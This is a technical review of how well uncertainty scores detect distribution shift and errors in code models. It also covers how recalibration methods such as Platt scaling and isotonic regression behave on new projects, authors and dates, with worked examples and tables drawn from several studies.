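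| Time: 2019 | 0.9% | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Time: 2021 | 2.7% | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| Project: Spring to Gradle | 4.3% | 51.0 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| Project: Hibernate to Hadoop | 48.4% | 62.5 | 51.0 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 61.1 |
| Project: Presto to Elasticsearch | 57.6% | 49.3 | 50.1 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 55.2 |
| Author: first test author | 1.0% | 50.8 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 |
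| Author: second test author | 45.4% | 59.4 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Author: third test author | 49.0% | 60.1 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 53.6 |

For code completion, no score had an AUC above 60%. Softmax had 47% to 50% under time shift, 56% to 59% across projects and 51% to 53% across authors. Dropout had 50% to 51% under all three shifts, and its AUPR of about 75% under time shift also comes from tied scores.

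Li and colleagues concluded that detection improves as the shift grows. The method-name results for changes of author fit this, since the softmax AUC rises from 51% to 59% and then 60%. The results for changes of project don't, since the softmax AUC rises from 51% to 62% and then falls to 49% as the loss of accuracy grows from 4% to 48% and then 58%. All five scores did worse on Presto and Elasticsearch than on Hibernate and Hadoop, even though accuracy fell more on the first pair.

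Faulty scores explain part of this. Temperature scaling had failed on both pairs, and the Presto model's softmax confidences seem to have been close to 1 for nearly every output. But dropout, Dissector and mutation also lost 6 to 9 points between the two pairs. For completion, the shift doesn't grow steadily from one project pair to the next, because the losses were 17%, 23% and 20.5%.

Dissector was about as sensitive to shift as softmax, beating it in 10 of 18 comparisons across both tasks. It reached 66% on Hadoop and beat softmax on all three project pairs for method names. Li and colleagues also described Dissector as insensitive to shift, with most of its values around or below 50%. That is true under time shift, but nearly every other score was also that low there.

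The researchers thought mutation was more promising for detecting shift than for detecting errors. On completion, its AUC was about 60% for the first and third test authors, while no other score exceeded 54%. But the first author's code lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, and mutation was at chance for the second author, whose code lowered it by 3 points. Under time shift, mutation's AUC fell from 55% to 51% and then 43% as the code got newer, so it was wrong more often than right on the newest code.

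### How much of this is error detection

A score that finds errors also detects some shift, and the earlier rule for a perfect error detector extends to imperfect ones. Suppose that right outputs keep the same spread of scores after the shift, that wrong outputs do too, and that only the share of errors changes. Then:

shift-detection AUC = 50% + rise in error rate × (error-detection AUC − 50%)

For the third author's method names, the error rate rose by 22.4 points, and softmax had an error-detection AUC of 87.1% on validation code. The formula gives 50% + 0.224 × 37.1% = 58.3%, and Li and colleagues measured 60.1%. The same calculation works for their other tests:

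| Test | Rise in error rate (points) | Softmax, expected | Softmax, measured | Dissector, expected | Dissector, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Hibernate to Hadoop | 26.6 | 57.7 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Names: Presto to Elasticsearch | 27.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Names: third test author | 22.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Completion: Presto to Elasticsearch | 10.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
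| Completion: third test author | 3.4 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Completion: 2021 release | 1.2 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 49.7 |

Every measured value is within about 5 points of the expected one. These scores may therefore have detected mostly the extra errors, and added little information about where the code came from. Even a perfect error detector would have reached only 61% on the third author's method names, so the low values in the 2021 tables don't show that the scores are bad at finding errors.

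Softmax did best relative to the formula on code completion in a new project, where its confidence may have fallen on right tokens as well as wrong ones. The calculation is rough because it uses error-detection results from unshifted code, and Li and colleagues found that error detection gets worse after a shift.

### A much more distant project

The 2024 study tested shift detection on only one pair of projects, BigCloneEval and Ruoyiplus. Their tokens differ far more than those of any projects in the study's main test sets. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama on BigCloneEval and used Ruoyiplus as the shifted code. Where they computed several scores from one method, the table gives the range of their AUCs.

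| Method | Completion | Method names |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| Temperature scaling, with entropy | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| Dropout | 69.3–73.1 | 64.8–67.8 |
| Ensemble | 63.8–66.5 | 61.9–64.0 |
| Dissector | 73.6–74.9 | 66.7–68.6 |
| Mutation | 77.2–78.3 | 73.8–75.4 |

Mutation detected the shift best on both tasks, although it had been weak at finding errors. Li and colleagues suggest that severely shifted inputs may lie close to the decision boundary. Ensembles were among the best at finding errors and made the best predictions on Ruoyiplus, but on completion they detected the shift less well than plain softmax. All five members were trained on the same project, so they may have made similar predictions on unfamiliar code.

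Even mutation would be weak at detecting shift in single inputs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 78% means that a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs would flag about 29% of shifted ones. Softmax, with an AUC of 70%, would flag about 18% of shifted inputs at the same 5% rate.

The ranking also rests on one pair of projects. Any difference between the two, such as function length, could have helped one method more than another. Li and colleagues did not report shift detection for their time, project and author sets, so we don't know whether mutation would still rank first on the milder shifts that usually occur in a code editor. In the 2021 tests on such shifts, mutation never had the highest AUC for method names.

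### Detectors that measure distance

A model can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, and a score based on that confidence will miss the input. Distance-based detectors use the model's internal representation of the input, a list of often several hundred numbers, rather than its answer. They treat each program's list as the coordinates of a point and measure how far a new program's point lies from those of the training examples.

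The nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the k-th closest training example. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance to the centre of the closest class, adjusted for how widely the training examples spread in each direction:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the representation of the new input, μ is the average for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in h vary and how they vary together. Suppose h has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A program that differs from μ by 5 in the first number has a distance of 5, which is unusual, but a program that differs by 5 in only the second number has a distance of 1, which is not.

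Both detectors need access to the model's inner layers, as Dissector does. The nearest-neighbour detector also requires the company to store representations of the training code and search them for every input. The Mahalanobis detector needs only the class averages and the covariance matrix. Estimating an average for each class is feasible for a few hundred contest problems, but with a vocabulary of 17,000 tokens, many of them rare, some averages would depend on a handful of examples.

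A more basic limitation of distance is that the representations of two projects can differ in ways that don't affect the answer, such as comment style, and can leave out differences that do.

### What CodeS found

In CodeS, Hu and colleagues tested four detectors on their small classifier of contest programs: softmax, Mahalanobis, ODIN and outlier exposure. ODIN applies a high temperature and slightly alters the input before scoring it, while outlier exposure trains a new network on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

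The clearest test used programs for problems outside the training set, so every answer had to be wrong. The softmax score had an AUC of 79% to 91% on the three data sets, compared with 53% to 71% for Mahalanobis, 50% to 61% for outlier exposure and 13% to 61% for ODIN. Hu and colleagues concluded that detectors designed for images and text don't carry over to code, and that only the simple softmax score works well.

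A control experiment split the data at random, so that there was no shift to detect. Three of the detectors had AUCs close to 50%, as they should, but ODIN had 63% on Python75 and 38% on another data set. With 10,000 or more programs in each half, chance should move the AUC by only about a point, so something in the procedure other than shift must have separated the halves. ODIN's most striking success, an AUC of 83% for author shift on Python75, is therefore doubtful.

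The remaining results show a pattern that Hu and colleagues don't discuss. The next table orders the shifts by how many points of accuracy the network lost:

| Shift and data set | Accuracy lost (points) | Softmax AUC | Mahalanobis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Python75 | 36.5 | 82.8 | 56.7 |
| Syntax tree, Python75 | 25.8 | 77.9 | 57.8 |
| Tokens, Python800-S | 25.4 | 64.5 | 50.5 |
| Tokens, Java250-S | 23.2 | 68.7 | 49.5 |
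| Syntax tree, Java250-S | 10.8 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| Author, Python800-S | 10.3 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| Time, Python75 | 4.9 | 57.9 | 50.0 |
| Author, Java250-S | 3.0 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Syntax tree, Python800-S | 0.1 | 49.7 | 48.3 |
| Author, Python75 | 0.1 | 48.2 | 50.2 |

The shifts rank in the same order by softmax AUC as by loss of accuracy, except for one pair. Softmax therefore gave a rough indication of how much harm a shift did, and it showed no response to the two harmless shifts. But the signal is weak for moderate losses. Accuracy on Python800-S fell 10 points with a new set of authors, yet a program by one of them had higher uncertainty than a familiar program only 58% of the time.

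The 2026 extension, *CodeS+*, used several pretrained code models and again found that detectors from other fields do not generalise to code. It also found that fine-tuning had limited benefits in repairing the damage from a shift.

### Pretrained models in 2026

Shi and colleagues ran their nine detectors on five pretrained models and averaged the results over the models and data sets for each kind of shift:

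| Shift in classification tasks | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Lowest and highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 55.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 53.6–58.5 |
| Tokens | 57.1 | 66.3 | 63.4 | 53.8–66.3 |
| Author | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 51.4–53.1 |
| Time | 51.0 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 50.0–57.4 |

Here the distance-based detectors did better than softmax, the reverse of the CodeS result. Pretraining may be the reason, because a model trained on a large amount of code may represent differences between programs that a small network does not.

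A detector with an AUC of 57% is still poor at flagging shifted inputs. Shi and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measured the share of shifted inputs it rejected. The nine detectors rejected between 5% and 16%, depending on the shift, compared with the 5% that random rejection would achieve.

The results for author and time shift are less worrying than they look, because accuracy barely changed. Time shift was tested on only one classification data set, where accuracy rose slightly. Nearest neighbours, the detector that responded most to this shift, had an AUC of 57%, and it would have flagged code that the models handled slightly better than before.

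It's unclear whether syntax shift is the opposite case, with a large loss and poor detection. The loss was largest on Python75, at 12.6 to 15.7 points, but Shi and colleagues give only AUCs averaged over five data sets, which are below 59%. Their detectors may have done better on Python75 alone. In CodeS, softmax had an AUC of 78% for syntax shift on Python75, 60% on Java250-S and 50% on Python800-S, an average of 63%.

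Tasks other than classification give clearer evidence that harm and detectability can part:

- In code search, changing the tokens cut the mean reciprocal rank by 12 to 41 points. The relevance score of the best match detected this shift with an AUC of 87%, but the entropy of the ranking was at 49%, so one signal from the same model worked well and another didn't work at all.
- In program repair, a change of syntax cut the share of exactly correct repairs by 7 to 11 points. The entropy of the predicted tokens had an AUC of 43%. The models were thus more often less uncertain on the shifted programs, although they repaired fewer of them correctly.
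- When library functions changed, the distance between representations detected the shift with an AUC of 68%. CodeT5 solved 6 points fewer tasks after the change, whereas PLBART, another pretrained code model, solved 2 points more. With only 134 test tasks, 2 points is about three tasks, so the gain may be chance.

The highest AUC in the study, 99%, was for translation between programming languages. Shi and colleagues got it using the probability the model assigned to the reference translation, which a deployed tool wouldn't have. They also left out large models like CodeLlama, so it isn't clear whether their ranking of detectors holds for the models in current code editors.

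### Detectors designed for code

Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built two detectors of shifted data for code search, in which a model finds the function that matches a description. They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a pretrained code model, to give similar representations to a comment and its own code, and dissimilar ones to mismatched pairs. One of the detectors, COOD, uses the similarity between comment and code as its confidence score and flags poorly matched pairs as shifted.

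COOD+ also learns from examples of shifted code. Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the training data with examples of each of four kinds of shift, and added a small classifier that separates shifted from familiar pairs. The detector multiplies the classifier's probability by a rescaled similarity score. The table gives the AUC for each kind of shift:

| Kind of shift | COOD, Python | COOD, Java | COOD+, Python | COOD+, Java |
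|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow instead of GitHub | 86.6 | 92.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Comments paired with the wrong code | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Comments with some words shuffled | 72.8 | 75.8 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Code that uses the wrong variable | 49.2 | 48.7 | 97.9 | 91.1 |
| All four together | 80.5 | 79.1 | 98.6 | 96.8 |

COOD+ has by far the best results of any detector covered here, but it was trained on examples of every kind of shift on which Yan and colleagues tested it. COOD, which was trained without such examples, did no better than chance at detecting code with the wrong variable, even though that mistake can break a program. A company can produce training examples by shuffling comments, but it can't produce examples of code from a customer whose code it has never seen. An algorithm inserted the wrong variables, so COOD+ may have learned patterns specific to that algorithm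 as well as the signs of a real bug.

None of the four is a shift of project, author or date. The change from GitHub to Stack Overflow comes closest, and Yan and colleagues matched the lengths of the two sets so that a detector couldn't tell them apart by length. It is still a larger change than a move between two Java projects, because the text is users' questions instead of developers' comments, and the code is answers to those questions. COOD and COOD+ also need a comment with every piece of code, and a programmer in the middle of a line usually hasn't written one.

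Yan and colleagues tested COOD+ on code search. Replacing 15% of the test pairs with shifted ones lowered GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank by about 5% to 6%. They then filtered the pairs with COOD+, using a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar ones. On Python, this raised the mean reciprocal rank to 73.1, compared with 70.2 when they used the true labels to remove exactly the shifted pairs.

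Yan and colleagues suggest that the detector also removed low-quality familiar pairs that resembled shifted ones. The size of the gain supports this. If 5% of the familiar pairs had contributed nothing, removing them would have raised 70.2 to about 73.9, so COOD+ seems to have removed many of the pairs that the model handled worst. This is to be expected, because the search model ranks code by the same similarity that the detector uses. Part of the benefit therefore came from error detection.

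Adding a detector can also make the search model worse at search. An outlier-exposure method using the same shifted examples had an overall AUC of about 95%, but it required training the search model differently. On the original Python test set, the resulting model's mean reciprocal rank was 50, compared with 69 for the ordinary model.

### Why a shift alarm can't replace an error filter

Suppose the company had a perfect shift detector and used it to hide every suggestion in unfamiliar code. In the 2021 study, the Presto model completed 50% of tokens correctly on Presto and 40% on Elasticsearch. The detector would hide the 40% of Elasticsearch suggestions that were right and show the 50% of Presto suggestions that were wrong, so its AUC for detecting errors would be only 55% on an equal mix of the two.

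Shift detection is more naturally a question about a whole codebase, where even a weak score can reveal a shift clearly. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 53% means the two averages differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 2,000 independent completions from each source, that difference is more than three times its standard error. Completions from the same file tend to resemble one another, so the company would need more than 2,000, but an active programming team would soon produce enough.

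With so much data, though, almost any new codebase would set off the alarm, including one on which the model works well. The company would learn only that a new customer's code differs from its training data, which it could have assumed without the test. The absence of an alarm isn't reassuring either, because the program-repair results show that a model can become less certain of its right answers or more certain of its wrong ones without a matching change in accuracy.

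An alarm can still help the company decide which code to examine first or collect for retraining. But the company has to measure accuracy to find out whether the shift does harm. This is fairly easy for completion, because the editor can compare each suggestion, including those it didn't show, with the token the programmer eventually types. A random sample of 400 of these comparisons estimates accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

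## Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether recalibration helps

Once a company has compared a sample of suggestions with what programmers typed, it can also check whether the confidence shown beside them matches how often they are right. If suggestions marked 80% are right only 60% of the time, the company can fit a correction. Such corrections usually work well on code like the examples used to fit them but less well on other code, and they rarely help a filter choose better suggestions.

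### What the corrections fit

Temperature scaling fits one number. Platt scaling fits two, a slope w and an intercept b, by logistic regression on outputs already marked right or wrong:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w × score + b))

The slope sets how quickly the corrected confidence rises with the score, and the intercept raises or lowers it for every output. In a yes-or-no task, changing the intercept can move a confidence of 50%, which temperature scaling always leaves unchanged.

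Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It looks for values that never fall as the score rises and that lie as close as possible to the outcomes, measured by squared error. Where a higher score goes with lower accuracy, it merges the neighbouring outputs and gives them all their average accuracy. The ten invented completions from the opening example would come out like this:

| Original confidence | Outcomes, from lowest score to highest | Corrected confidence |
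|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | wrong | 0% |
| 0.66 to 0.74 | right, wrong, wrong | 33% |
| 0.78 to 0.90 | right, right, right, wrong | 75% |
| 0.94 to 0.98 | right, right | 100% |

The calibration error on these ten outputs is now zero, but the 0% is based on one example and the 100% on two. A new completion with an original confidence of 0.95 would appear as certain. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose Platt scaling in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* partly because isotonic regression tends to overfit on data sets of the size common in software engineering.

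### Why a correction fitted on old code can fail on new code

Suppose a model gives each completion either a high or a low score. The company fits a correction on 100 completions from old code, of which 70 are right, and then uses it on a new project where only 50 of 100 are right:

| Score | Old code: right / all | Accuracy | New code: right / all | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 / 62 | 90% | 40 / 50 | 80% |
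| Low | 14 / 38 | 37% | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| All | 70 / 100 | 70% | 50 / 100 | 50% |

The correction turns a high score into 90% confidence and a low score into 37%, which exactly matches the accuracy for each score on the old code. On the new code, the average corrected confidence is 64%, which is 14 points higher than the accuracy.

The score finds errors equally well in both projects. In each, 80% of the right completions and 20% of the wrong ones get a high score, so the AUC is 80%. Only the share of errors differs. The same assumption, that only the share of errors changes, predicted the 2021 shift-detection results to within about 5 points, so the example is probably not far from what happens in practice.

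A correction can still work when accuracy falls, though, as long as outputs with the same score are as likely to be right as they were before. If high-scoring completions in the new project were still right 90% of the time and low-scoring ones 37%, but only a quarter of completions got a high score, accuracy would be about 50% and so would the average corrected confidence. The company needs labelled outputs from the new project to check whether outputs with the same score are still as likely to be right.

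Zhou, Sha and Peng (2024), in *On Calibration of Pre-trained Code Models*, tested five pretrained models for this failure on four code-understanding tasks. The models could be overconfident on data like the training data, and both temperature scaling and label smoothing helped. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the right answer slightly below 100% during training. On data from other sources, the overconfidence got worse and both remedies became less effective. The same happened with distorted photographs, so the image results carried over to code in this case.

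Recalibration can also fail to help when the data has not been deliberately shifted. *On the calibration of Just in time Defect Prediction* (2025) reports calibration errors of 7% to 35% for models that flag risky code changes, and finds that recalibration did not consistently help.

In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) fitted a Platt correction on about 20,000 pieces of Java, Python and Kotlin code, then applied it to 24.8 million code completion suggestions that programmers had seen in their editors in the first half of 2025. Programmers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

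| Confidence | ECE, fitting data | ECE, real use | Brier score, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 37.9% | 30.1% | 0.300 |
| After Platt scaling | 4.1% | 9.2% | 0.195 |
| Average acceptance rate for every suggestion | – | – | 0.192 |

The correction removed most of the calibration error in real use, although the remaining error was more than twice as large as on the fitting data. The corrected confidence still had a slightly worse Brier score than a constant 26% for every suggestion.

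Project and author shift can't fully explain this, because the measure of a good completion changed along with the code. In the fitting data, a completion counted as good if it was close to the original code, whereas in real use it counted as good if the programmer accepted it. Programmers reject correct suggestions for many reasons, such as having already decided what to type.

### What the methods did for CodeLlama

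Li and colleagues measured calibration and abstention for the same methods in 2024, on unshifted code and on three levels of shift. They rated each method against plain softmax confidence:

| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation with accuracy | Quality of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | among the best | among the best | better |
| Dropout | among the best | among the best | better |
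| Mutation | among the best | no better | better |
| Ensemble | better | better | among the best |
| Dissector | no better | better | among the best |

Temperature scaling, dropout and mutation reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) most, ensembles reduced it slightly, and Dissector didn't reduce it. The ranking was nearly reversed for abstention, where ensembles and Dissector performed best and mutation was only slightly better than the baseline.

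This is partly because most of these methods produce two different numbers. For calibration, Li and colleagues used the probability from the averaged logits of the dropout runs, ensemble members, mutants or snapshots. For abstention, they used a separate uncertainty score, which was the label change rate for mutation and the agreement between layers for Dissector. The table therefore shows that a method can produce well-calibrated probabilities without producing a good uncertainty score for abstention, but it doesn't show that one number can be badly calibrated and still rank outputs well.

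Averaging alone may explain mutation's low calibration error. Suppose one mutant gives two candidate tokens logits of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. The first mutant assigns 98% confidence to the first token, and the second assigns 88% to the other. Their average logits, 2 and 1, give the first token a confidence of 73%. Averaging mutants that disagree therefore lowers confidence, which reduces the calibration error of an overconfident model even if right outputs lose as much confidence as wrong ones.

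On photographs, ensembles had the lowest calibration error under heavy distortion. They had only a small effect on CodeLlama, possibly because five copies of one pretrained model agree too often for averaging to lower their confidence much.

Li and colleagues also warn that temperature scaling is prone to degrade under shift, but their evidence is mixed. They cite its F1 score, which fell like the baseline's. A temperature never changes which token ranks first, so the two F1 scores are always identical and don't measure calibration. Temperature scaling was among the best methods on calibration error. The study shows these errors only in a chart, where the axis ends at 16%, and gives no figures for how much each method's error grew with the shift.

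To draw the abstention curves, Li and colleagues removed a growing share of the most uncertain outputs and calculated the F1 score of the rest. Every uncertainty method gave a higher F1 than keeping all the outputs. For code completion, F1 approached 100% among the most confident outputs. For method names, the curves end at about 80% on unshifted code and about 65% on the most shifted code, so even a very selective tool would suggest many wrong or partly wrong names in an unfamiliar project.

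Part of the ensembles' lead comes from better predictions. Their F1 on code completion before any abstention was 69.6% under the most severe shift, averaged over time, project and author, compared with 67.9% for the plain model. Dissector also started at 67.9%, so its lead must come from better choices about which outputs to drop. Ensembles and Dissector also led on Ruoyiplus, the much more distant project, though abstention was less effective there.

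### Why recalibration usually leaves a filter unchanged

Suppose an editor always shows the most confident half of its suggestions. A strictly increasing correction f gives a higher result whenever it starts from a higher score:

s₁ > s₂ if and only if f(s₁) > f(s₂)

The suggestions therefore stay in the same order, so the top half contains the same ones as before. This is true for any coverage, so neither the accuracy of the kept suggestions nor the AUC can change.

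Recalibration can, however, change which completions pass a fixed threshold. In the opening example, five completions have a confidence of at least 0.80, and four of them are right. Subtracting 0.20 from every confidence halves the calibration error, but then no completion reaches 0.80 and the editor shows nothing. If the company lowers its threshold to 0.60, the editor shows the same five completions, including the wrong one, so recalibration has made the threshold easier to interpret but hasn't caught any more errors.

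In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang tested whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether recalibration helps, using seven code models and 13 uncertainty scores. One task was to find vulnerable functions in two C projects, and the other was to classify programs from a contest site as correct or as one of three kinds of failure. Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted each recalibration method on validation data and applied it to the test data without further tuning.

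For CodeBERT's entropy score in vulnerability detection, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 12.9% to 2.2% but didn't improve the ranking of predictions. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve stayed near 0.754, which left plenty of room for improvement. CodeBERT was right 63% of the time on this task, so a random ranking would score about 0.63 and a perfect one about 0.92.

Temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse, raising the ECE of CodeBERT's plain confidence from 14.6% to 20.3%. This is weak evidence about ordinary temperature scaling, because Rathnasuriya and Yang scaled the finished uncertainty score instead of the logits. With their method, an output with an uncertainty of zero keeps a confidence of 100% at any temperature.

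Their most dramatic improvement turns out to be almost empty. In defect prediction, isotonic regression cut the ECE of CodeBERT's mutual information score, which measures total entropy minus expected entropy, from 72.1% to 0.1%. A constant can do that. If every output gets a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, the Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and the published values are very close to this:

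| Model, defect prediction | Accuracy | Brier score of a constant | Reported Brier score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 84.4% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| RoBERTa | 82.2% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder | 76.2% | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 79.8% | 16.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| CodeLlama | 77.9% | 17.2% | 17.3% |

The table leaves out GraphCodeBERT because its published values repeat RoBERTa's. The study's captions label these Brier scores as vulnerability detection, but its text gives the same range for defect prediction, so the captions are probably swapped.

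Two other results support this. For CodeBERT, the average gap between confidence and accuracy and the largest gap in any bin were both 0.10%, and the two would be equal if every output fell into a single bin. Across the models, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve for this score was 0.77 to 0.84, about the same as when outputs are rejected in random order.

Rathnasuriya and Yang call the merging of many scores into one value "bucket collapse" and warn that it makes a filter unstable. If 3,000 outputs share a confidence of 84%, a threshold must keep or drop them all, and keeping only half requires an arbitrary choice. Platt scaling can have a similar effect when the original scores barely differ. In Lin and colleagues' program-repair experiments, a single Platt correction of the average token probability put every output into one confidence band for 5 of 14 models.

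*Beyond Confidence* covers neither code summarisation nor code completion and introduces no shift, so it can't show how well any correction works when the project, author or date changes. However, a strictly increasing correction to a single score doesn't change how that score ranks predictions, whatever the task or shift.

### Separate corrections for different groups

Fitting a separate correction for each group of outputs can change how outputs rank across groups. Suppose variable names scored 0.8 are right 50% of the time, while brackets scored 0.7 are right 95% of the time. A single increasing correction always ranks those names above the brackets. Separate corrections change the scores to 0.5 and 0.95, so a filter that keeps the highest-scoring outputs keeps the brackets first. If the correction for names is increasing, their order stays the same, so the filter is no better at telling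 a right name from a wrong one.

Lin and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group code-revision examples by their text and original confidence. Each cluster had a minimum of 50 to 150 labelled examples, and they fitted a separate Platt correction to each. A new output gets the nearest cluster's correction. If it fits no cluster, it gets either the shared correction or none. Separate corrections worked better than a single one, mostly on edits that answer a reviewer's comment and less on repairs of bugs and vulnerabilities. This advantage may be somewhat overstated, because they report the clustering settings that did best on the calibration measures themselves. A customer's code may also fit none of the clusters, and then it gets no tailored correction.

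The reviewer-comment task also shows that a correction can leave confidence too low. Lin and colleagues fitted the correction on reviews from before 2022 and tested it on rewritten versions of reviews from 2022. With CodeLlama-70B, 72% of the edits brought the code closer to the right version, but the length-adjusted probability of the whole edit had an ECE of 31% after a single Platt correction. If all of that error were overconfidence, average confidence would be above 100%, so the correction must have given at least some outputs too little confidence. A company that always lowers confidence on new code could make this kind of error worse.

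Koohestani and colleagues tried corrections for each programming language, each programmer, and each programmer on each project. Language made no consistent difference. The ECE fell from 9.6% to 8.3% for Python but rose from 8.2% to 10.0% for Java. The personal corrections learned continuously, and each one made its predictions for a batch of suggestions before learning from it. In the table, skill is the percentage by which the Brier score beats a forecast of the average acceptance rate:

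| Correction | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 9.2% | −1.5% |
| One per programmer | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| One per programmer and project | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Per programmer and project, little activity | 9.5% | −4.0% |
| Per programmer and project, much activity | 6.5% | 1.2% |

For projects with little data, a project-specific correction was worse than the shared one, and even with plenty of data the gain was small. Personal corrections brought a larger gain, lowering the Brier score from 0.195 with the shared correction to 0.166. However, simply predicting each person's average acceptance rate, updated as new suggestions came in, did almost as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how often each person accepts suggestions, and very little from learning which ones they accept.

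### Recalibrating with a few labels from the new project

These results suggest keeping the shared correction at first and changing as little as possible. If correct and incorrect outputs each keep the same distribution of scores in the new project, the company needs to estimate only one new number, the model's accuracy on that project.

In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, so the odds of a right completion fell from 2.33 (70:30) to 1. Dividing the odds for every corrected confidence by 2.33 repairs the correction. This lowers a confidence of 90% to 80% (odds of about 9.3 become 4) and a confidence of 37% to 20% (odds of about 0.58 become 0.25). Both now match the accuracy in the new project. With Platt scaling, the company gets the same result by subtracting 0.85, the natural logarithm of 2.33, from the intercept and leaving the slope unchanged.

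Even a rough estimate of accuracy helps. With 100 labelled completions, the company might measure an accuracy between 40% and 60%. The corrected confidence for high scores would then be between 73% and 86%, which is closer to the true 80% than the original 90%.

This repair fails if the new project changes the scores of right or wrong outputs. For example, if the customer has replaced a common helper function, the model may complete the old name with very high confidence, giving many wrong completions high scores. The company can check for this by measuring accuracy separately for high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. If the repaired confidence matches accuracy in one group but not the other, the company needs enough labels to refit the slope as well.

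Measuring the ECE takes more labels than recalibrating does. With 100 outputs spread evenly over ten bins and an accuracy of about 70% in each, a perfectly calibrated score would still have a measured ECE of about 11%, because ten outputs give only a rough estimate of a bin's accuracy. With 2,000 outputs, it would be below 3%. For a small sample, comparing average confidence with accuracy in two or three large groups is safer.

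## Scoring whole summaries and multi-line completions

A tester has to combine token probabilities to get a single confidence score for a sentence of documentation or a ten-line completion. The tester also has to decide what counts as correct, because there are many ways to describe the same function or write code that does the same job.

### Combining the token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and bases each on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole output is therefore the product of the token probabilities:

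p(output) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the output gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a line of 10 tokens scores 0.82 and a function of 100 tokens scores 0.13, although the confidence per token is the same in both.

Averaging removes most of this effect. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by n, while the geometric mean takes the nth root of the product. A third option is the lowest probability of any token. Three invented completions show how much the choice matters:

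| Completion | Product | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, all at 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 tokens, nine at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 30 tokens, all at 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The second completion might contain a `>=` where the model gave `>` about the same probability, and that one token could be a bug. The arithmetic mean still ranks this completion above the first. Using the lowest token probability as the score reveals the doubtful token, but a longer output has more chances to contain one, so this score also depends on length.

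A new project can lower all four numbers without making the output worse. The model may assign a low probability to a customer's helper function `fetchLedgerRow` even where it is the right function to call. Sequence probability can therefore help detect shift, but it also produces false alarms about errors.

### Two good summaries share the probability

Suppose a model summarises a function that counts the lines in a file. For the first word, it gives "Counts" and "Returns" a probability of 0.45 each, and wrong words share the other 0.10. Every later word has a probability of 0.98, and each word is one token.

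| Summary | Tokens | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the lines in a file | 6 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Returns the number of lines in a file | 8 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Suppose a model gives about 40% probability to each of two summaries of a function, and a programmer would accept either. The chance of a good summary is about 80%, but multiplying the token probabilities gives whichever one the model writes a confidence of only about 40%. If the model puts 60% on a single wrong summary of another function, that summary ranks above both good ones.

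The geometric mean brings the numbers closer to 80%, but only by coincidence. It also reverses the ranking of the two summaries, because the longer one contains more easy words.

A score could instead add up the probabilities of all summaries with the same meaning. That gives 0.80 here. Researchers call the entropy over these groups semantic entropy, and it is 0.50 if the wrong summaries count as one group, compared with 1.06 over the individual summaries. Computing it requires several sampled outputs and a reliable way to tell which of them mean the same thing.

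### What counts as correct

Each common definition of a correct output makes its own kind of mistake:

| Definition | Requirement | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the same text as the original | rejects good alternatives |
| Sub-token F1 | shared parts of a name | rewards wrong names with familiar parts |
| Similarity to a reference | a similarity above some threshold | accepts a false sentence that resembles a true one |
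| Human rating | approval by reviewers | depends on a few people and a few examples |
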